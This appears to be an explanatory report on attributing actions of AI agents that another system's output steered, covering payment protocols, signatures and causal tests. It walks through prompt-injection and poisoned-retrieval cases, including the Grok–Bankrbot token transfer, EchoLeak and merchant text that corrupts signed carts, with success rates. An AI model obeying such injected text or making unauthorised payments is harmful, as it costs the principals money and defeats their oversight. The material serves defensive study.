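# Attributing an AI agent's action when another system's output caused it

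## How one system's output comes to steer another system's authorized action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software. People and companies use agents to pay invoices, publish code, sort mail and agree to terms of sale. An agent has to read a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, stored documents, incoming email and other agents' replies, and any of it can change what the agent does next. An *induced action* is an action that an agent takes with valid credentials because another system's output steered it. An attacker may have arranged this, or someone may have made a mistake.

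When another system's output causes an agent's action, the action is hard to attribute. The bank or website that receives the request can see that it is properly signed, but not which text led to it. People also mean different things by "attributing" an action. An engineer may want to find the input that triggered it, while the bank wants to know whether the payment stands.

### How an agent reads and acts

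In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent failures as controlled experiments. They count a program as an agent if a language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function of other software that the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends money to a bank account.

An agent works in a short cycle. The program around the model sends it a text containing standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model answers with a line of text that names a tool and fills in its details, such as an amount and an account number. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model gives one action per turn and a run ends after at most 10 to 26 turns.

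The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *deployer*, who is sometimes also the principal, configures the agent, connects its tools and puts it into use. The deployer also stores the passwords and signing keys, usually in the surrounding program. That program attaches them to whatever call the model produces, so the model doesn't need access to them. A payment order therefore reaches the bank with correct credentials whether the account number in it came from the user or from a stranger's email.

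When several AI systems work in a chain, the one that makes the final tool call, signature or payment is the *acting agent*. An *upstream system* is any model, tool, document store or website whose output the acting agent reads before it acts.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

Older software usually keeps commands separate from the data they work on. A well-built database query marks a customer's name as data, so the database engine never runs it as a command, whatever the customer typed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models offer no such guarantee. A model receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden request for approval, both requests are in the same input,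 and nothing in the model's construction makes one a command and the other data.

Developers try to help the model distinguish between sources of text with role tags, which label each passage as the user's words, the model's own reasoning, a tool's output and so on. The model is supposed to treat text labeled as tool output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the differences that the tags caused.

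Ye and colleagues then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in the user's tags, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so their style had outweighed their label. These scores come from one open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others, and it showed up in behaviour too. Forged "reasoning" planted in a model's input succeeded in 61% of attempts, but in only 10% after they reworded it to keep the argument and remove the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

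Labelling outside text as data makes it less likely to steer an agent, but it still can. An investigator therefore cannot rule out an email as the cause of a payment just because the system had marked it as data. David C would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party can get to act on its behalf.

### Three routes to an induced action

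Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to pay a supplier's $40,000 invoice. The purchasing agent needs the supplier's bank details, so it asks a second agent, which reads the company's email. The mailbox contains the genuine invoice and a later message from an attacker posing as the supplier, which gives a new account number. The email-reading agent passes on the new number, and the purchasing agent signs a transfer to that account. The company decided to pay the supplier $40,000 but never decided which account the money should go to.

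If the attacker's message contained text telling the software to replace the old account number, this is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. But a message with no instructions could have the same effect. Fraudsters have long sent human clerks false notices that simply state new bank details, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch such a notice.

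How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that plants hostile text in the material agents work with, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Newer models were not reliably safer: GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents that had made the news and found that harm ranged from none in 138 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Rebuilt versions of twelve published exploits against commercial products did damage in only 2 of 180 runs. Published exploits may be easier to resist than new ones, though. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work largely by recognising known attacks, which would leave newly worded attacks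 as dangerous as before.

The models also did well in a test close to the invoice case. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes language-model agents that operated a cryptocurrency wallet and whose tasks included a spoofed invoice carrying an attacker's address. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model both ignored the invoice. Each model was run only once, however, and the experimenters had told the agents they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. The purchasing agent in the running example is also worse placed than those two models, because it never sees the suspicious email, only another system's tidy answer with a number in it.

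*Poisoned retrieval* is the second route. Many agents search a document store for the best matches to a question before they answer or act. Anyone who can write to the store can plant false information or instructions there for a later search to find. EchoLeak, which security researchers disclosed in 2025, worked this way on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches its user's mail and files. An outsider sent the user an email. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could bring up that email along with internal documents. The email's text then led Copilot to put internal data into a web address, which the user's software opened automatically, without the user clicking anything or needing to have read the email.

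When Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak, the attack failed against every model they tested; Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted request as an attack and refused. False reference material can work better than planted commands. In the wallet tests in *Proof-Gated Signing*, the documentation the agents consulted listed a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains. Both models proposed to deposit money in it, and only checks outside the model stopped the deposits.

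The remaining route is simple error, with no attacker involved. In the invoice case, the email-reading agent might miscopy a digit or pick up the details of another supplier with a similar name. As before, the purchasing agent would receive a wrong account number stated with no sign of doubt, and would sign the transfer.

Most of the recorded damage is accidental. Of 72 incidents in which agents caused harm in actual use, Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 and attributed only 2 to prompt injection. Public reports are an uneven sample, and many of the 62 involved an ordinary hazard in the agent's surroundings, such as a test that shared its database with a live website, rather than a false statement from another system. Innocent text can still steer an agent. When the same researchers took 208 harmful runs and had the model choose again at the harmful step, removing third-party text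 written without hostile intent at least halved the rate of harm in 21 of them.

Grok and Bankrbot were an early public example of two systems acting on each other in this way. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers questions in public on the social network X. Bankrbot, the trading agent of a company called Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in plain language in their posts. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) recounts that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok proposed DRB, short for DebtReliefBot, and the user launched it through Bankr. More launches followed. Within a week Bankrbot had stopped interacting with Grok on X, to end what a news headline in the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) called an unintentional spree of token creation.

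### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer of 4 May 2026

Fourteen months later the same pair of systems moved 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger.

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reprints a statement in which Bankr said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys to it. According to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, the security firm SlowMist instead called it a custodial wallet, one that a company looks after for its user, and said Bankr had generated it automatically. Bankr's description is hard to reconcile with BeInCrypto's statement that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Under both descriptions, xAI did not run the wallet.

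CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the transfer in four steps. First, the wallet gained wider permissions through a Bankr Club Membership token, a digital collectible that let its holder make transfers and use other functions. According to most accounts, the attacker sent this token to Grok's wallet as a gift. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker identified one there beforehand, and treats the token as part of the explanation.

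Next, the attacker posted a message to Grok on X in Morse code, with some further scrambling. Grok translated it, as people often ask it to do. Its public reply was a plain English request to send the tokens, and it tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot, which monitored X for requests of this form, treated the reply as an order from the holder of Grok's wallet and carried it out.

Some of these steps are better documented than others. The transfer is on a public blockchain, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives its transaction number and block. The attacker's post, which started the sequence, is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its wording is known only from other people's descriptions.

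The recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. SlowMist valued them at $174,570, or about six thousandths of a cent each. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives $155,000 to $180,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The figures probably differ because the writers checked the price at different times, and the price of a small token changes quickly.

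Accounts of the return differ more. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% had been returned and left the other 20% for discussion with the community of DRB holders. AMBCrypto and BitcoinWorld report that 80% to 88% was returned in two other cryptocurrencies, though AMBCrypto adds that official statements had not fully confirmed the recovery. The AI Incident Database entry gives no percentage and records only that linked funds were "later returned or converted". None of these accounts supports a full return. They also disagree about motive. BitcoinWorld describes a negotiation in which the attacker kept the remainder as an unofficial reward for finding a flaw. A group of holders called the DRB Task Force described it as plain theft and said the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

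The fault is easier to place in the connection between the two systems than in either one alone. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, meant to prevent this kind of chain between language models. 0xDeployer said a later rewrite of the agent omitted the rule, and that Bankr has since added a stricter one. SlowMist likewise blamed the direct conversion of Grok's words into a transfer command, with too little checking of who wanted the transfer.

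Model quality also mattered. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline, none of their five main models repeated the transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, did. A more careful model might have refused to pay. It is less clear whether a more careful model in Grok's place would have refused to translate a line of Morse code. A list of approved recipients, enforced outside both models, would have stopped the payment however careful the models were.

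### Five questions about one transfer

"Who was responsible for the Grok transfer?" has no single answer because it combines at least five questions. Each requires its own kind of evidence, and in this case each has a different answer.

1. *Which input caused the action?* Bankrbot acted on Grok's public reply, so that is the nearest cause. The reply would not have existed without the Morse code post, and on most accounts the transfer would have failed without the membership token.

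2. *Where did that input come from?* Grok published the words, but the attacker had composed them. Grok changed their form and added nothing to the request. Tracing the text leads past Grok to an X account that no longer exists.

3. *Who had authority over the action?* Authority is the right to decide that an action be done, or to fix one of its details. Under Bankr's own rule that right went with control of Grok's X account. The attacker influenced what the account posted without controlling it, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI chose to make a payment. The most plausible answer is that nobody with authority decided on this transfer. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, an article for a company that sells tests for AI agents, remarks that whoever could influence Grok's activity on X effectively controlled the wallet. As a description of the security that is right,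 but it does not give the attacker any right to the money.

4. *Whom does the action bind?* On the blockchain the transfer counts as one from Grok's wallet, and it is final. Whether the law would also treat it as the act of the wallet's owner is a separate matter, and it is not even clear who the owner was. xAI ran the chatbot but not the wallet, Bankr disclaimed the keys, and the DRB community did the bargaining over the money.

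5. *Who pays for the harm?* The attacker gave back roughly four fifths. The rest of the loss lies for now with whoever owned the tokens, and Rivera Campos notes that other DRB holders saw the price swing when the attacker sold. A court could still move some of that loss to Bankr for dropping its rule against Grok's replies, even if it found that Bankr had neither written the request nor had any authority over the wallet.

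## What a valid signature or credential proves

The blockchain accepted the Grok transfer because it carried a valid signature for Grok's wallet. A bank would accept the purchasing agent's $40,000 transfer for the same reason. It is tempting to conclude that whoever owned the money decided to send it, but a signature alone does not support that conclusion. People treat a signed action as evidence of up to four things:

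- a certain key produced the signature;
- the key's holder permitted that use of it;
- nobody altered the content after signing;
- the principal wanted this action.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Suppose the program around the purchasing agent signs the transfer order.

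1. The program runs the order through a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Changing one digit of the order gives a completely different hash.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature: *s* = Sign(private key, H(order)).
3. It sends the order and *s* to the bank.
4. The bank hashes the order it received and runs Verify(public key, H(order), *s*). The check succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and the order still has the same hash.

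A successful check shows that the company's key produced the signature and that the order has not changed since. If a criminal changed the account number while the order was on its way to the bank, the check would fail. In the invoice case, the attacker's account number was already in the order when the program signed it, so the check succeeds.

*Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, says a signature gives assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information" and that the information did not change afterwards. The first assurance claims slightly more than the mathematics proves, because the mathematics identifies a key, not a person. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, a property known as non-repudiation. This makes it hard for the company to deny that its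 key signed the order, though the company can still argue that someone deceived its agent.

Many credentials prove less than a signature does. An access token, for example, shows only that the sender of a request had the token. Unless the request is also signed, the token is no evidence that the request's content is unchanged.

### The confused deputy

Permission to use a credential is an old problem in computer security. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

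Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the write destroyed the billing records.

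Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare authorized it to write statistics and the user authorized it to write the user's output, but it could not indicate which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, the term David C adapted for language models. Bankrbot was also a confused deputy, because it could move tokens out of Grok's wallet and a stranger without that power composed the request.

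Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using. Some applications needed more than two authorities, however, and the change did not extend easily to rights other than file access. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a thing and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, even if they knew its name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

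Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security company, recommends capabilities for AI agents, and part of that remedy applies here. Suppose the deployer gives its purchasing agent a capability to pay only the supplier's registered account. The agent then can't pay the account number in the attacker's email. But the deployer has to build the capability from a reliable record. If the email-reading agent supplies the account details, the capability will point to the attacker's account.

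The rest of the remedy relies on the compiler's code writing statistics in one place and debugging output in another, which let a programmer assign the right capability to each. A language model lacks that separation. An agent's instructions and outside text arrive together, and Google describes reliably telling them apart as a critical challenge. Capabilities limit which actions outside text can cause, but they do not protect the agent's choice among those actions. If an agent properly holds capabilities to pay either of two suppliers, false text can lead it to pay the wrong one, and no capability check will fail.

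### From a valid signature to the principal's act

The bank might argue that the company itself made the $40,000 transfer. Its argument would need four premises.

A valid signature proves that the company's key signed exactly this order, but the person who approved it may have seen something different on the screen. Faulty or hostile software can show a manager one account number and send another to be signed, and the signature will still be valid. A program that approves a summary of an order without checking the order itself is exposed to the same risk.

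Someone without the company's permission can produce a valid signature by copying its key from a computer's memory or exploiting a key that was badly generated. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) describe several such routes in *Beyond the Mandate* and point out that in all of them "a valid signature proves only that the relevant key was used". Unauthorized access to the key is rarely the issue with induced actions, because the deployer connected the agent to the key on purpose.

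Permission to use a key does not cover everything the key signs. In Hardy's example, Tymshare licensed a compiler to write statistics but never agreed to lose its billing records. The company likewise allowed its agent to pay a supplier, not a stranger. The bank can fairly reply that it could not see this limit, because the company had connected its agent to a key that could sign payments to anyone. That is a good reason to make the company bear the loss, but it does not show that the company permitted the payment.

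A principal who permits an action has not always decided on it. Anyone who delegates a choice accepts results they would not have picked, so an employer who lets a clerk buy any office chair under $300 cannot disown the purchase just because they dislike the chair. But if the seller lied to the clerk about which chairs were in stock, the employer did not get the clerk's judgement of the chairs actually on sale, even though the purchase was within the clerk's permission. The employer had wanted that judgement when delegating the choice.

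The objections to the last two premises are the strongest for induced actions, and a better signature scheme would not answer them. The law may still hold the principal to the payment, as payment rules on authorization sometimes do, but this assigns the risk without establishing what the principal wanted.

The bank complained that it could not see the company's limits. A technical solution is for the principal to write the limits down and sign them, so that the bank or merchant can check each action against them.

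### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) takes this approach to purchases. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines signed statements called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed form for one specific purchase.

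| Mandate | Who approves it | What it binds | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user | Limits such as allowed merchants and acceptable items; the agent's public key | Merchant |
| Open payment | The user | Limits such as payee, amount and budget; the agent's public key | Wallet provider, card network, payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The exact cart that the merchant signed | Merchant |
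| Closed payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Payee, amount, payment method and the same cart | Wallet provider, card network, payment processor |

When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, then shows the mandates to the user, obtains consent and signs. When the user will be away, they approve AP2's open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so a thief cannot attach a stolen payment mandate to a different purchase.

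In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent, rather than the user, holds the key that signs the user's mandate. Merchants then rely on that company to have obtained the user's consent.

In AP2, what a screen displays can also differ from what a key signs. One example request in its documentation puts the text for the confirmation screen, with the amount "USD 150.00", in one block and the mandates, with the amount as 15000 cents, in another. The signature does not show that the two agree, so everyone depends on the trusted surface to display the mandates accurately. The 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues catalogue include a summary that differs from the signed fields and a hijacked screen on which the user approves a decoy.

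The shopping agent reads product listings, chooses a product and drafts the mandates before anyone signs them, so text injected into a listing can influence the draft. The signed mandates protect the draft from later changes, but they don't record what the agent read. An investigator would have to find that in a log.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a testbed they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The merchant's catalogue includes a claim that such a purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent should have objected, but an earlier change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The screen presents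 the higher ceiling as headroom, the user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the user approved the higher limit, but only because of a false reason in the merchant's text.

### Tests of the protocol

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) measured how often merchant text changes what a shopping agent does. They built an AP2 shopping system from four agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs with honest listings, no irrelevant product ranked first. When one product's description contained hidden instructions about ranking, that product ranked first in all ten runs, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's constraints. In ten more runs, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' account data and succeeded twice. The test was small and used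 a single shopping task, and the user still had to approve the cart before a top-ranked product could be bought.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on AP2's own sample software for version 0.2.0. The user was honest, and the attacker was a merchant who wrote misleading product text. They tried three kinds of text:

- An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of 50 runs.
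- An instruction to corrupt the cart, for example by adding an item or inflating a price, worked in 56% of 50 runs. The corrupted carts still carried valid signatures.
- A false statement of fact, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued, led the agent to recommend a more expensive one in 73.3% of 90 runs. This text contained no instruction at all.

The success rates of the two instruction attacks apply to a persistent attacker. Louck and colleagues reworded the attacks over three rounds, which raised the lookup attack's success rate from 32% to 90%. They ran those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the false statement on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The older model had accepted the false statement in only 23.3% of runs, so the upgrade made this problem worse. The acceptance rates of the other 15 Google models they tried fell between those of these two models.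 GPT-5.5 accepted the statement in 41.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. A model can evidently learn to check such claims, but a merchant or bank that receives a signed cart has little control over which model prepared it.

How the text arrived also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false product claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed the claim in all twelve trials when it fetched a web page containing the same sentence.

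AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If injected text leads an agent to a bad product, AP2 relies on checks on the mandate's limits to keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded".

The tests partly support them. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own checks to corrupted purchases from 27 models. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. The ceiling missed all 597 unrequested add-ons because they left the total unchanged. But these checks work only if someone sets the limits, and AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none. AP2's vendor has accepted the lookup attack as a moderate-severity bug. The findings on false statements were still under review when the paper appeared.

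A limit on losses is also a weaker guarantee than the "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" that AP2's general principles call for. Suppose a user sets a $100 budget, and a false claim about stock availability leads the agent to a $90 product when a $60 one would have met the user's needs. The budget limits the loss, but the valid mandate is poor evidence that the user wanted the $90 product.

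Louck and colleagues then tried a version of Hardy's remedy, treating the user's signed request as a grant of capabilities. Their software gives the agent a single-use token tied to the current session, so the agent can no longer name another customer's account. It also compares each line of the cart with the listing the agent displayed. These checks blocked the lookup attack and every kind of corrupted cart they tested, with no false alarms. But the checks rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from false statements, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. This is the expected limit of capabilities, since the agent had made a permitted choice for a bad reason.

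For those carts, the researchers fell back on a rule that asked the user to confirm whenever the agent picked a more expensive product than the request needed. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the user had set no budget, but none of the 8 with a budget. The rule helps only if users read the confirmation prompt before they approve it.

### Signed delegation credentials

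An open mandate is a *delegation credential*, a signed statement in which a principal identifies an agent's key and states what the agent may do with it, usually until an expiry date. The agent signs each action with that key and presents the credential alongside it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is now developing AP2 as a standard. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, argues that agent payments need a shared system of this kind for identity, consent and delegation.

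A credential that includes limits signed by the principal mainly improves the evidence of permission. A merchant can compare the order with those limits instead of inferring permission from the agent's ability to use a key. Separate keys for the agent and the user also let an investigator tell their signatures apart. A thief who copies the credential cannot use it without the agent's key, and an early expiry date gives a thief who has both less time to misuse them.

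The credential covers only the agent it names. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another outside its scope. In the invoice case, the bank would learn nothing from a credential for the purchasing agent about the email-reading agent that supplied the account number.

The wording of a credential's limits can determine whether the bank is able to stop a fraudulent payment. Suppose the company signs a credential for one payment of $40,000 to the account in its supplier register. The bank can then reject the attacker's account, because the company has already decided where the money should go. If the credential instead allows one payment of up to $40,000 for the supplier's invoice and names no account, the signatures will all be valid and the bank will send the money to the attacker.

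## What it means to say that one input caused the action

Once the $40,000 has reached the attacker's account, an investigator will want to know which of the texts the agents read caused the payment. *Causal attribution* means finding the input or step that caused a given action. The investigator is looking for an *actual cause*, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Test results show how often a given injection tends to work, but not whether it caused a particular payment.

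### The but-for test

The most common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The attacker's message in the invoice case easily passes this test, because without it the email-reading agent would have found only the genuine invoice and passed on the supplier's real account number.

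Whether the message counts as a but-for cause depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. Without the message, a payment of $40,000 would still have gone out, but to a different destination. The message is therefore a but-for cause of the payment's destination, but not of the fact that a payment was made. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that causation holds between specific properties of events, not between whole events, and that the legally relevant harm determines which properties matter. They also warn against adding details to get a desired answer. For example, describing the outcome as "a payment prompted by an email in blue type" makes the blue type necessary for the outcome.

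The test also needs a specific alternative to what happened. "If the driver had not been speeding" could mean that they drove at the limit or that they stayed at home. Wright and Puppe report that lawyers change only the condition at issue and leave everything else as it was. Someone investigating an agent has to be equally specific, because deleting the attacker's whole message tests something different from deleting only the instruction inside it.

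### Three harder cases

Three variations on the invoice case cause trouble for the but-for test or show how little it reveals.

- **Duplicate documents.** The email-reading agent also searches a document store, where an attacker has planted two false supplier records. Both give the attacker's account number, and either would have convinced the agent on its own.
- **Joint errors.** There is no attacker. The email-reading agent miscopies the account number, and a checking agent that should have compared it with the supplier register approves it. The money goes astray only because both agents fail.
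- **Backup injection.** The mailbox contains two hostile messages with the same account number. The agent acts on the one it reads first and stops looking. Without that message, it would have read the other and acted on that.

With duplicate documents, removing either one doesn't change the action, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the false number came only from them. Neither message in the backup injection is a but-for cause either, although one alone caused the action and the agent never read the other. Both joint errors pass the but-for test, but so would an error that was enough on its own.

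Wright and Puppe argue that cases with more than one sufficient cause are not rare in law. They may be common in attacks on agents too, since an attacker has reason to plant several copies of a false record.

### The NESS test

Wright and Puppe's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Hart and Honoré published the basic idea in 1959. Puppe and Wright developed their versions independently of each other, in 1980 and 1985.

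Under this test, each false record in the duplicate-documents case is a cause. One record is sufficient for the payment to be misdirected when combined with the company's request to pay, the agent's tendency to accept what the store contains and the agent's access to the signing key. Without that record, the remaining conditions are not sufficient. The same reasoning applies to the other record. In the joint-errors case, every sufficient set contains both errors, so each is a cause.

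In the backup case, the message the agent read belongs to a complete sufficient set. The other message is not a cause, because a sufficient set containing it would also need the agent to have read it, which never happened. Wright and Puppe give the comparable case of a victim who drinks a lethal poison but is beheaded before it takes effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts reach matching results for human acts. They hold both wrongdoers liable when either one's act would have been sufficient alone, but they do not hold someone liable whose act was pre-empted by another.

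Drinking the poison guarantees death if there is no antidote, so in one sense it was sufficient. Wright and Puppe reply with a stricter sense, in which every condition in the causal process must actually have been met. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) makes the test more precise by defining a direct cause and then linking direct causes into chains. The unread message has no such chain, because the agent never acted on it.

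Wright and Puppe disagree about whether weak contributions count as causes. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's account only when it has at least two units of supporting evidence, and it finds a detailed forgery worth two and a vague note worth one. Wright would count the note as a cause, because part of the forgery's weight plus the note would have been enough. Puppe would not, because the forgery was enough by itself and the note was not.

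Wright also holds that information contributed to a decision if the decision-maker considered it and it counted in favour of the decision. That may be the most natural standard for an agent that read many documents, but it is hard to apply because a log can show that the agent read a note without showing how much the note counted.

### Structural models and the Halpern–Pearl definition

Computer scientists have tried to make such judgements calculable. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses *structural causal models*. A model *M* has a set of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the others. Background facts outside the equations form the context, *u*. To find out what would have happened if a variable *X* had had the value *x′*, the investigator replaces its equation with *X* = *x′* and recalculates everything that depends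 on *X*. This is written [*X* ← *x′*].

In Halpern's modified definition, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold. *X* may be one variable or several. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left.

- **AC1:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2(aᵐ):** There are a set of variables *W*, whose actual values are *w*, and another value *x′* such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. If *X* had been different while the variables in *W* kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
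- **AC3:** *X* is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

If *W* is empty and *X* is a single variable, this definition is the but-for test. It extends that test by letting the investigator hold other variables at their actual values. Earlier versions also let the investigator set those variables to values they never had, so some odd things counted as causes.

For the backup injection, let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be 1 if each email is in the mailbox, *A*₁ and *A*₂ be 1 if the agent acts on it, and *P* be 1 if the attacker gets the money:

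- *A*₁ = *E*₁
- *A*₂ = *E*₂ ∧ ¬*A*₁ (the agent acts on the other email only if it has not acted on the first)
- *P* = *A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ (either is enough)

The agent never acted on the second email, which it left unread, so *A*₂ is 0. If the investigator freezes *A*₂ at 0 and sets *E*₁ to 0, *A*₁ becomes 0 and so does *P*, so the first email is a cause. Setting *E*₂ to 0 leaves *A*₁ and *P* at 1 whatever else the investigator freezes, so the second email is not a cause.

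This works only because the model includes what the agent did with each email. If it included only *E*₁, *E*₂ and *P*, the equation would be *P* = *E*₁ ∨ *E*₂ and the emails would be indistinguishable. An investigator therefore needs the *trajectory*, the ordered record of what an agent read, decided and did in one run.

The case of joint errors is simpler. Let *R* stand for the email-reading agent's mistake and *C* for the checking agent's approval, so that *P* = *R* ∧ *C*. Setting either *R* or *C* to 0 makes *P* 0, so each is a cause. The pair fails AC3 because changing just one of them is enough to change the outcome.

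The equation for the duplicate documents is *P* = *D*₁ ∨ *D*₂. Setting *D*₁ to 0 leaves *P* at 1, even if *D*₂ is frozen at its actual value of 1. *P* becomes 0 only if both documents are changed. Under the modified definition, the pair is therefore the cause, and each document is only *part of a cause*. The NESS test counts each document as a cause. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition. But his definition separates duplicate documents from joint errors, which matters in practice because correcting one agent would have saved the money in the joint-error case, while deleting one false record would not have saved it in the duplicate case.

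Adding variables to the model can change the result. Suppose the model also includes whether the agent relied on *D*₁ alone, on *D*₂ alone or on both together. It relied on both, so "*D*₂ alone" was false. If we hold that variable false and remove *D*₁, the model has no remaining route to the payment. The same reasoning applies to *D*₂, so each document is now a cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes these variables cares how the outcome came about. Two careful investigators can therefore reach different conclusions about the same run, and an attribution is hard to assess unless the investigator publishes the model behind it.

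Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the same three-part form to other accounts of counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some philosophers now accept several notions of actual cause instead of searching for one.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

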